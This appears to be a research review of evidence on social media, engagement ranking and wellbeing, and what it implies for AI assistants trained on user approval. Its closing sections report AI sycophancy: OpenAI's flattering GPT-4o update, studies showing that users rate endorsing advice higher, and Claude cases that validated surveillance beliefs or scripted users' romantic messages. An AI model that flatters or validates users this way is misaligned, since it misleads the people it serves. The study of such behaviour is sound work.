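Haidt and Rausch make a testable prediction that a widespread reduction in adolescents' use would substantially improve wellbeing across the population. If Australia enforced its rule well enough to halve the share of under-16s using social media, a gain of 0.2 SD for each child who stopped would raise the average by nearly 0.09 SD, which eSafety could detect with its full sample. If nothing improved within two years, even among girls of 11 to 13, Haidt and Rausch would have to accept that the effect was much smaller than they thought. They could reply that the benefits go to children who get through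 all of puberty without social media, and those who were 10 when the rule began won't turn 16 until 2031.

The contrary result most likely to persuade Odgers, Orben and Przybylski would be a clear improvement in the Bradford trial, followed by a similar one in Australia that didn't also appear among 16- and 17-year-olds, whom the rule doesn't cover. The improvement would also need to appear in sleep data or medical records, to rule out the effect of pupils' expectations.

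The average might also stay flat while reports of sextortion and hospital admissions for self-harm fell. Haidt and Rausch would be right that the products were unsafe for a minority, and the sceptics would be right that social media did little to the typical teenager. None of these results would show what caused the decline that began around 2012, because the products and the teenagers using them have changed since.

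## Was the ranking algorithm to blame?

The deactivation trials couldn't separate the effect of Facebook's ranking algorithm from the effect of everything else people gave up, such as their friends' posts, the advertisements and the arguments. The distinction matters for AI because developers of assistants also optimize for people's reactions but haven't copied the rest of the product.

Most of the experiments that changed only the ranking measured what people saw or what they thought about politics. Two large ones also measured wellbeing, and neither found a clear effect.

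### What engagement ranking selects

The best evidence that engagement ranking shows people things they don't want comes from Twitter. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected, for each of 806 users, the top ten tweets in the user's normal feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read both sets, mixed in random order, and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

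The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 SD. They also made readers angrier, by 0.27 SD overall and 0.37 SD for political tweets. Readers felt slightly more anxious, sad and happy as well. The researchers had expected the algorithm to leave people happier and less angry, because Twitter tested its ranking partly on whether users came back.

Overall, users wanted the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18 SD). Engagement was therefore a passable guide to which tweets people wanted, except for political tweets, where it was a poor one.

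Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted less like it, then showed the ten with the highest scores. These tweets made people happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's choices did. But the third feed was less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Asking people what they want can produce a feed that is more pleasant but also favors their political side. Critics fear something close to this from assistants trained on approval.

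All these figures describe reactions to single tweets. A person can be annoyed by a tweet and forget it a minute later, so the study doesn't show that the algorithm made anyone's day or life worse.

### Switching the algorithm off and on

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023) moved a sample of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. The amount of uncivil content they saw fell on Facebook, but the amount of political and untrustworthy content rose on both platforms. Their political knowledge and polarization didn't change significantly. The study didn't report on wellbeing.

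A later trial on X gives reason to be careful with that result. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

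Switching the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Switching it off didn't move views back, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in their chronological feeds. A trial that only switches an algorithm off can miss effects the algorithm has already had. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

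Gauthier and colleagues also asked about life satisfaction. It was 0.033 SD lower among people who switched the algorithm on and 0.010 SD lower among those who switched it off, but chance could easily explain both differences. The estimate for switching it off is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published p-value, that runs from a gain of about 0.03 SD to a loss of about 0.05 SD. The estimate for switching it on is less precise because only about 1,200 people had started on the chronological feed. Its interval includes a loss of up to 0.10 SD, which would be larger than the average benefit of quitting Facebook.

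### Reordering the posts

Researchers can also leave the algorithm running and reorder its choices with a browser extension. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X for ten days in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). They moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party down in some people's feeds and up in other people's. When people answered questions inside the feed, showing them fewer of these posts reduced anger by about 5 points on a 100-point scale and sadness by nearly 4. Showing more of them increased both by about the same amount. Emotions did not differ significantly after the experiment, so the effects were probably brief.

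The largest trial of this kind lasted much longer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, starting shortly before the 2024 US election. Two rankings favoured posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of them also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans and the other with posts likely to interest both parties. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

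Participants answered the WHO-5, which asks how often in the past two weeks they had felt cheerful, felt calm, felt active, woken up rested, and found their daily lives interesting. Averaged over the five rankings, the effect on their scores was −0.003 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.03. No single ranking had a detectable effect. The rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 SD.

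| Trial | Change to the feed | Time before the final measurement | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Not reported |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on X switched on | 7 weeks | −0.033 SD, not significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on X switched off | 7 weeks | −0.010 SD, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile political posts on X | 10 days | Less anger and sadness in the feed, no significant effect afterwards |
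| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | 3 to 4 months | −0.003 SD, not significant |

The null result in the last row is limited evidence that engagement-based ranking is harmless. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three platforms combined, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. The researchers designed the rankings to reduce polarization or inform people, not to make them happier. The rankings also started from posts that the platforms' own algorithms had already selected, so engagement optimization still influenced every feed in the trial.

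Any effect of ranking on wellbeing is also likely to be small, because quitting Facebook improved wellbeing by only 0.06 SD. If the algorithm were responsible for half of that, fixing it would improve wellbeing by 0.03 SD, which neither trial could have detected reliably. Still, the trials are evidence against the idea that engagement ranking makes the average adult much unhappier.

### Facebook's points for conversation

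Facebook began favouring "meaningful social interactions" in January 2018 and presented the change as good for users. Documents later leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager, showed how the company scored these interactions. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a substantial comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected.

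Before those adjustments, a post with 100 likes earned 100 points, while one that drew four long, angry comments earned 120. Facebook had wanted people to talk to their friends and family, but its scoring gave friendly and hostile comments the same weight.

Publishers and politicians noticed, and Facebook's researchers reported that some political parties in Europe had shifted towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. According to internal memos, misinformation and violent content were also unusually common among reshared posts. Staff proposed dropping a part of the formula that rewarded posts likely to set off long chains of resharing. Facebook did so for political and health content in 2020, but Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if that would significantly reduce interactions.

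The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reported that Facebook also cut the angry emoji's weight in its ranking algorithm in stages, from five points to zero. After the final cut, in September 2020, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were as active as before.

Facebook replied that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system and that it had a team working to limit the damage. It also said that partisan divisions grew for decades before the company existed. Both points are reasonable, and the second is a good answer to anyone who blames the 2018 change for polarization in general. But neither explains why Facebook kept parts of a formula that its own staff had linked to harmful content.

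These reports cover what people posted and saw, so they can't show whether the change made users unhappier. Facebook's motives were also mixed, since the documents describe worry inside the company that people were commenting and posting less. Even so, the case shows how a plausible idea about wellbeing can go wrong once a company turns it into a score. An AI developer that rewarded long, personal conversations because they seemed meaningful could make a similar mistake.

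### Sleep reminders that kept people up

In the spring of 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users recruited 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed 200,000 users, half of whom the platform had randomly chosen to be more likely to see the reminders.

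For those users, the platform added a small bonus to each reminder's ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

where f is the usual score and b is the bonus. The platform removed the bonus as soon as one reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so it boosted at most one video per person. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

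During the campaign week, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. The increase in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks, though the platform had long since stopped boosting the reminders.

Luo and colleagues explain this as "forced exploration". Their account has four steps:

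1. The algorithm underestimates how much some users like videos involving celebrities, so it rarely shows them any.
2. Because these users see few such videos, they produce little evidence that would correct the estimate.
3. The campaign puts a celebrity in their feeds, and they respond with interest.
4. The algorithm learns from the response and goes on recommending related videos after the campaign ends.

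In support of this, they found that the algorithm began recommending more videos about games, anime and sports, which tend to appeal to people who like celebrity videos, and fewer about subjects such as books and farming. These shifts continued for eight weeks. If the reminders had an effect only because they were new, it should have faded quickly and not spread to other subjects.

The explanation is plausible, but the changes in the feed look too small to account for all of the extra use. Celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommendations in the campaign week. Even if the whole increase went to people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, celebrity entertainment would have made up only about 2.2% of their recommendations. Yet the researchers estimate that these people's late-night use nearly doubled. People also became more likely to play the videos they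 were offered, which could mean that the recommendations had improved or that the celebrities had worked as advertisements.

The experiment measured time on the app, not sleep or wellbeing, though more viewing at 3 a.m. probably didn't help anyone sleep. Whatever the mechanism, a company can't assume that a well-meant message will work as intended in a system that is still being trained to keep people watching.

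### Ranking by surveys and quality

If engagement ranking does harm people, platforms could rank by something else. The industry workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues is the best source on what happens when they try. Participants reported that platforms can retain more users by combining predicted engagement with measures of quality and predictions of how users would answer surveys about individual posts than by using predicted engagement alone. One useful sign of a post's quality is that people who usually disagree with each other respond well to it.

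This suggests that some bad recommendations come from optimizing over too short a period rather than from a conflict between users and the business. A sensational post may win clicks during a two-week test but make people less likely to be using the product a year later. However, most of the companies' tests are unpublished, and the participants favoured greater use of these signals. They also reported that ranking changes affect specific experiences, such as how often people are harassed, more readily than general wellbeing.

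Independent experiments provide some support. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the alternative rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes, or roughly a tenth. So X's own ranking apparently wasn't the best available for keeping these people on the site. But participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both of these rankings showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow.

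In a smaller test, Carroll and colleagues let 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, describe what they wanted in their own words. The users were more satisfied with their recommendations and no less engaged. But choosing a film is easier than choosing among thousands of posts, and users seldom use the controls that social media platforms already offer. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) found that ranking the comments under news articles by these qualities made readers see them as more respectful and trustworthy, but this doesn't show that the ranking improved readers' lives.

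### The missing experiment

No published trial has compared the wellbeing of people who used engagement-ranked feeds for years with that of people who didn't. Twitter could have run one, because it kept a randomly chosen group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed in a long-running experiment. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used that experiment to study politics, and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries.

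A short survey of that group and a comparison group could have detected a very small effect on wellbeing. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For a difference of 0.02 SD, that is about 39,000, or one in fifty of the accounts Twitter had set aside. The company would have had to check that unhappy users weren't leaving one group faster than the other.

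A better trial would recruit new users, including teenagers, because the algorithm hasn't yet shaped their habits or the accounts they follow. It would randomly assign them to different feeds for at least a year, on phones as well as computers. One group would have an engagement-ranked feed, another a chronological feed, and a third a feed ranked by predicted answers to surveys. Since people spend less time on chronological feeds, a fourth group should have the engagement-ranked feed with a daily limit that reduces its use to the chronological group's level. Otherwise, a benefit from spending less time on the app could be mistaken for a benefit from seeing better posts.

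Even this would leave out how publishers and politicians adapt to an algorithm, as they did to Facebook's in 2018. To include that, a platform would have to change the ranking for everyone in randomly chosen countries or language communities.

If people with the engagement-ranked feed were no worse off than the others, the harm from social media would probably have another cause and would be a weak reason to worry about training AI on approval. If they were worse off even with the time limit, the algorithm's choice of posts would be at fault. The survey-ranked group would then be the most informative about AI, because its feed would be optimized for approval.

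## Does choosing a product show that it is good for you?

Americans who use Facebook want about $100 on average to give it up for a month, which suggests that it is good for them. But people whom researchers paid to quit reported feeling slightly better, which suggests that Facebook is slightly bad for its users.

Economists have offered several explanations. People may use social media more than they intend to, or stay on it only because everyone else does. Or the platforms may give people things they value that questions about mood don't cover.

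### What people want for leaving

For *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users of four platforms. They asked each person for the smallest payment they would take to deactivate a platform for a month, a measure called willingness to accept. The averages were $101 for Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. Across all American users, that comes to between $53 billion and $215 billion a year for each platform in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

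Anyone can claim to need $1,000 to quit Facebook, so economists set up the question to reward honest answers. In the usual method, a computer draws an offer at random after the person has named a price. If the offer is at least that high, the person quits and gets the money. Otherwise they keep their account and get nothing. Suppose Facebook is worth $50 to someone who asks for $80. If the computer offers $60, they miss a deal that would have left them $10 better off. Usually only a few randomly chosen participants face a real offer, but nobody knows in advance who they will be.

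So the answers are probably sincere, but they can still be a poor guide to what is good for the people who gave them.

### Habit and self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether people use social media more than they want to. They define addiction as habit formation, in which using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow, combined with self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In spring 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

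To study habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less per day than the others. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes less per day for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that.

To study self-control, the researchers gave 60% of participants, also chosen at random, a way to set daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override one immediately. Nobody was paid to use the limits, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. People happy with the time they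 spent would have had no reason to pay for a restriction.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes that limits saved, because every minute of overuse also feeds the habit. The size of this effect can be roughly checked from the payment results. If the later reductions kept shrinking at the rate they did from 19 to 12 minutes, they would add up to

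19 / (1 − 12/19) ≈ 52 minutes

A temporary cut of 56 minutes would therefore lead to another 52 minutes of cuts, spread over later three-week periods. At that rate, a permanent cut of 22 minutes would grow to about 22 × (1 + 52/56) ≈ 42 minutes, fairly close to the full model's 48.

Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The survey also guided people through setting limits that matched the amount of use they considered ideal. Few people use the screen-time limits already built into their phones. The researchers think this is partly because the tools are hard to find in the menus, but it may also mean that most people don't want limits very much until somebody mentions them.

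Overuse on this scale would explain why people regret some of their time on social media, but probably not why they would be better off without it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, puts the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year nationwide. That is less than 30 cents for each hour of overuse. The cost is low because the first minutes beyond what someone intended are nearly as good as the minutes before them, and only the last ones are much worse than doing something else. At the price users ask to give it up, three weeks of Facebook alone is worth about $70, so overuse of all six kinds of app cancels less than a tenth of that value.

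The estimate depends on simplifying assumptions, including a straight-line demand curve. With such a curve, the loss rises with the square of excess use, so someone with twice as much excess use loses four times as much. Heavy overusers could therefore lose far more than $4.62.

### How time can rise while benefit falls

Users' self-control problems also make it hard for even a well-meaning company to tell whether it is helping them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

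Their model treats a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only what the reflective self values as a benefit. For someone watching videos, it has four parts:

- p is the chance, after each video, that the impulsive self carries on to the next one automatically.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self is still interested.
- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while the interest lasts.
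- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to stop, but keeps watching until a video fails to grab the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each one costs the user W. So for anyone who visits,

expected videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

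expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that the user wants to watch ten videos on average. The platform then makes its videos harder to resist without making them any better, which raises p:

| p | Videos per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −4 |

A company that measured only time spent would consider each change an improvement. But at 0.9 a visit leaves the user worse off than not visiting, so a user who foresees this stops coming, and viewing drops from 14 videos to none. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

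Suppose the company had left p at 0 and found videos that kept the reflective self interested through 14 of them instead of ten. The visit would be just as long as when p is 0.8, so the company couldn't tell the two cases apart by visit length alone. But the benefit would be 14 × 0.5 = 7 instead of 1.

A change may make videos both more gripping and more worthwhile, so a rise in engagement isn't always bad. Lerman argues that algorithms are likely to favour the impulsive self because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements.

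The model can't fully explain why people felt better after quitting, though. The reflective self allows for the impulsive self's behaviour when deciding whether to visit, so a user who predicts that behaviour correctly never makes a visit that is bad for them on average. Only users who misjudge themselves can end up worse off overall. For example, a user who believed p was 0.8 when it was really 0.9 would expect a benefit of 1 and get −4. In the limits experiment, people who had neither payments nor limits did underestimate their future use, but only by about 4%. An error that small would matter mainly to people who were barely benefiting.

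### Staying because others stay

People with perfect self-control could still use a product they wish didn't exist. In a collective trap, each person uses a product because others do, though most would prefer that nobody used it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) looked for such a trap among American college students in summer 2023. They asked TikTok and Instagram users to put a value on going four weeks without the platform under three conditions.

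| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they needed if researchers had asked other students at their university to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participating students to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

It seems odd that the same people would want $55 to leave TikTok and also pay $24 to get rid of it. But the two figures compare using TikTok with different things. The $55 compares it with being off TikTok while everyone else is on it, and the $24 compares it with nobody being on it. In the researchers' framework,

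payment to quit alone = value of using it with everyone else − value of being the only one off it

If a campus where nobody has TikTok counts as zero, using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24, and being the only one off it is worth $55 less, or −$79. A typical user would most like nobody to have TikTok, but would rather use it with everyone else than be left out. Staying on it leaves them $24 worse off than if nobody had it, while leaving alone would make them $79 worse off. For Instagram, using it with everyone else is worth −$6, and being left out is worth $47 less, or −$53.

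In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also questioned students who didn't use TikTok, which gives a more direct check on the harm of being left out. Of these students, 83% would pay to have TikTok shut down on their campus. Including them raises the average amount students would pay from $24 to $43. If every participant counts equally, the non-users would pay about $64 each, close to the $79 implied by the users' answers.

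Some of this could be a general dislike of phones or technology companies. To check, the researchers asked students who used map apps the same questions, since people don't use those apps to keep up with each other. These students placed a large positive value on everyone having the apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The students were also valuing a shutdown that might never happen. The researchers said they would carry it out only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance at about 45%. Students who thought it more likely gave more negative values, so doubt about the shutdown probably didn't cause the result.

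The sample is a bigger weakness, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who agreed, 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who declined. The combined figure is about 47%, so this preference is common but may not be the majority view.

The TikTok answers are also less consistent than the averages suggest. About 60% of users would pay for a four-week shutdown on their campus, but only 33% said they would rather live in a world without TikTok. Many may want a month off TikTok along with their friends but not a permanent end to it. Users still wanted $39 to leave after other students had been asked to leave, so TikTok must offer them something besides a way to keep up with classmates.

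*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes a theoretical model by the economists Robert Akerlof, Richard Holden and DJ Thornton, in which a few people can start a trap by joining early for the visibility and status. As they join, staying away becomes worse for everyone else, until even people who dislike the platform sign up. A platform can gain users by intensifying the competition for likes and followers, even if the competition makes them worse off. When Instagram tested hiding public like counts between 2019 and 2021, users felt less lonely and had fewer negative emotions. Instagram then made hiding the counts optional instead of the default.

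The trap explains why people might demand money to leave a platform they wish didn't exist, but it doesn't easily explain the deactivation trials. The students wanted $55 to quit while their friends stayed, yet people who did this in the trials felt slightly better on average. People may overestimate how much they will miss. Among students who kept using a platform they wanted shut down, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that this fear may come partly from misperception. Alternatively, people who quit may lose something that doesn't affect their mood.

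### What mood surveys leave out

Some people argue that the payment a person would want for giving up Facebook is a better guide than surveys, because someone naming a price can take everything into account. A person might be a little calmer without Facebook and still want it back to see photographs of a grandchild or find out about local events. The people who knew less about the news after quitting in 2018 had lost a benefit of this kind.

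The differences between platforms fit this view. Aral and colleagues found that people looking for work valued LinkedIn more than other users did, and a job lead would hardly change someone's answer to a question about recent happiness. They also found that, of their connections, users most valued those to people they lived with or saw often. Connections to particular people accounted for only 8% of the platform's value on X and 24% on Facebook, with the other platforms in between. Much of the rest may come from news, entertainment and strangers' posts.

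This fits Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people accept a slightly worse mood in exchange for a useful service. People who were offered money to stop using it asked for enough to make up for what they would lose.

That is a good reason not to treat a gain of 0.06 SD in mood as the whole effect of quitting. But the payments are a flawed measure too. Aral and colleagues asked people to leave while everyone else stayed, so their figures include whatever people would pay to avoid being left out. In the student experiment, that method produced a value of $55 for TikTok, even though the students would, on average, have paid to have it gone. Users would lose something by leaving alone, but the billions of dollars in consumer surplus don't show that they are better off because the platforms exist.

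The amounts also vary between studies. Users in Aral and colleagues' study wanted $91 to leave Instagram for a month, about twice as much as the students wanted for four weeks. The students were younger and had agreed to a deactivation study, which may explain some of the difference. The students' price also included the trouble of sending the researchers screenshots to prove they had quit.

Payments and surveys therefore measure different things. A payment shows roughly how much someone expects to lose by leaving while others stay, which is useful to a government thinking of closing one person's account. A survey after a few weeks away shows how they felt, though it covers less of their life. Neither shows whether users would be better off if a platform had never existed. Even a trial in which whole groups quit would need to measure friendships, knowledge and work as well as mood to show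 that.

The trap looks much more important than self-control problems in money terms. Self-control problems cost the average adult a few dollars over three weeks. Taking account of people left out changed the value of TikTok to its student users from $55 to −$24, and only this adjustment turned a gain into a loss. The samples differ, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable.

### An assistant used alone

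Habit and weak self-control don't require other people, so they could affect someone who uses an AI assistant alone. A reply that ends by offering one more interesting thing could have much the same effect as the next video in a feed, and raise p in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. People who bring a task have a natural place to stop, so the risk is probably greater in open-ended conversation, especially with AI companions. People might also overuse an assistant by giving it tasks they meant to do themselves, even if this takes very little time. For example, a student who meant to write an essay unaided may give in at midnight and ask for a draft.

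Researchers could test this the way Allcott and colleagues did. They could let people choose in advance to block an assistant after a certain hour or for certain kinds of work, and see how many kept the block and what they would pay for it. If hardly anyone wanted one, that would be some evidence that people use assistants about as much as they intend to.

Pressure at school or work could make AI assistants a collective trap, even though they have no feed of friends' posts to miss. Suppose a teacher grades students against each other, and most of them use an assistant. A student might want $60 to give it up for a term while classmates kept theirs, yet pay $20 for the whole class to go without. By the same arithmetic as for TikTok, being the only one without it would be worth −20 − 60 = −$80 to that student, compared with nobody in the class having it. An employee whose colleagues use assistants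 to work faster could be in the same position.

These figures are invented, and many students and employees would no doubt want to keep their assistants whatever others did. If such a trap existed, it would come from competition for grades or promotion, not from training on approval, so an assistant trained without user ratings could produce it just as easily. It might also be easier to escape than TikTok's, because a teacher can have students write essays in a supervised classroom without anyone shutting down the product.

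## Do users approve of AI answers that serve them badly?

A rating should be a better guide than a click to whether an answer serves the user, because the person giving it has at least stopped to judge the answer. But it is a poor guide if people give high ratings to answers that are bad for them. The clearest real case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Users liked it in tests, but the company later withdrew it for being too flattering.

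### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with its April update. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another signal. It also included changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

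An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is

reward = primary score + w × predicted thumbs-up score

An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w, the weight on thumbs ratings, is 0.5, the honest answer wins by 1.10 to 1.05. If w is 1, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.4. Once w passes two-thirds, training makes flattering answers more common, even though nobody has told the model to flatter users.

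OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company's researchers had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide whether a model was ready measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called wrong.

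OpenAI finished releasing the new model on Friday, April 25. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good.

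This doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the problem. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem. The A/B test is stronger evidence against relying on approval, because it was a separate check and also favoured the flattering model. Yet OpenAI was watching user feedback, among other things, over the weekend when it changed its mind. People may enjoy praise at first but tire of it after several conversations. That would fit OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

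### Flattery that doesn't come from ratings

Many researchers assume that models become sycophantic because they are trained on people's preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They tested whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with the user's opinions, and validated users who asked for personal advice.

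Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. By then, the models had learned to predict text and had studied examples of good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. On the personal-advice test, their scores rose from between 41% and 53% before fine-tuning to between 75% and 84% after it. Preference training then raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, in a final stage that rewards answers a computer can verify and involves no human approval. During that stage, the rate at which a model called OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94%.

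So a developer could stop using ratings and still have a sycophantic model. But the study used small models and didn't test what happens when a company adds live ratings from its own product, as OpenAI did. User approval can also influence a model indirectly. OpenAI says the example answers it uses in fine-tuning come from people or existing models, and an existing model may have learned to flatter from its own users' ratings.

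### Advice about quarrels

Ratings could still correct flattery, whatever its source, if users rated flattering answers lower. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that users rated them higher. The researchers asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. Half talked to a version that endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models did, and the other half talked to one that disapproved.

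People who got the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about half a point higher, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person whom voters on a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply to that dispute. The effects on their judgement were larger. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. The effect was about the same whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI, although they trusted the AI less.

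It is less certain that the endorsing answers served people badly. A crowd had agreed on who was wrong in the invented disputes, but nobody heard the other side of the real ones. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper that they had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Some participants may have owed no apology, and the disapproving AI may have persuaded them to offer one. The experiments also had no group that reflected on the conflict without AI, so they can't show whether endorsement made people more stubborn or disapproval made them more contrite. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

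### Ratings of real conversations

Experiments like these use strangers and invented chatbots, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them individually. They looked for ones that could leave a person with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. In some, Claude agreed with users who believed they were under surveillance. In others, it wrote all of a user's romantic messages, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying.

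Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues classified about another half a million conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of risk. Where there were signs of actual harm, people who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. But people who had acted on Claude's words or judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values gave far fewer, often because they had come to regret it. One typical remark about a message Claude had drafted was "it wasn't me". Ratings seem to reflect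 harm only when users notice it.

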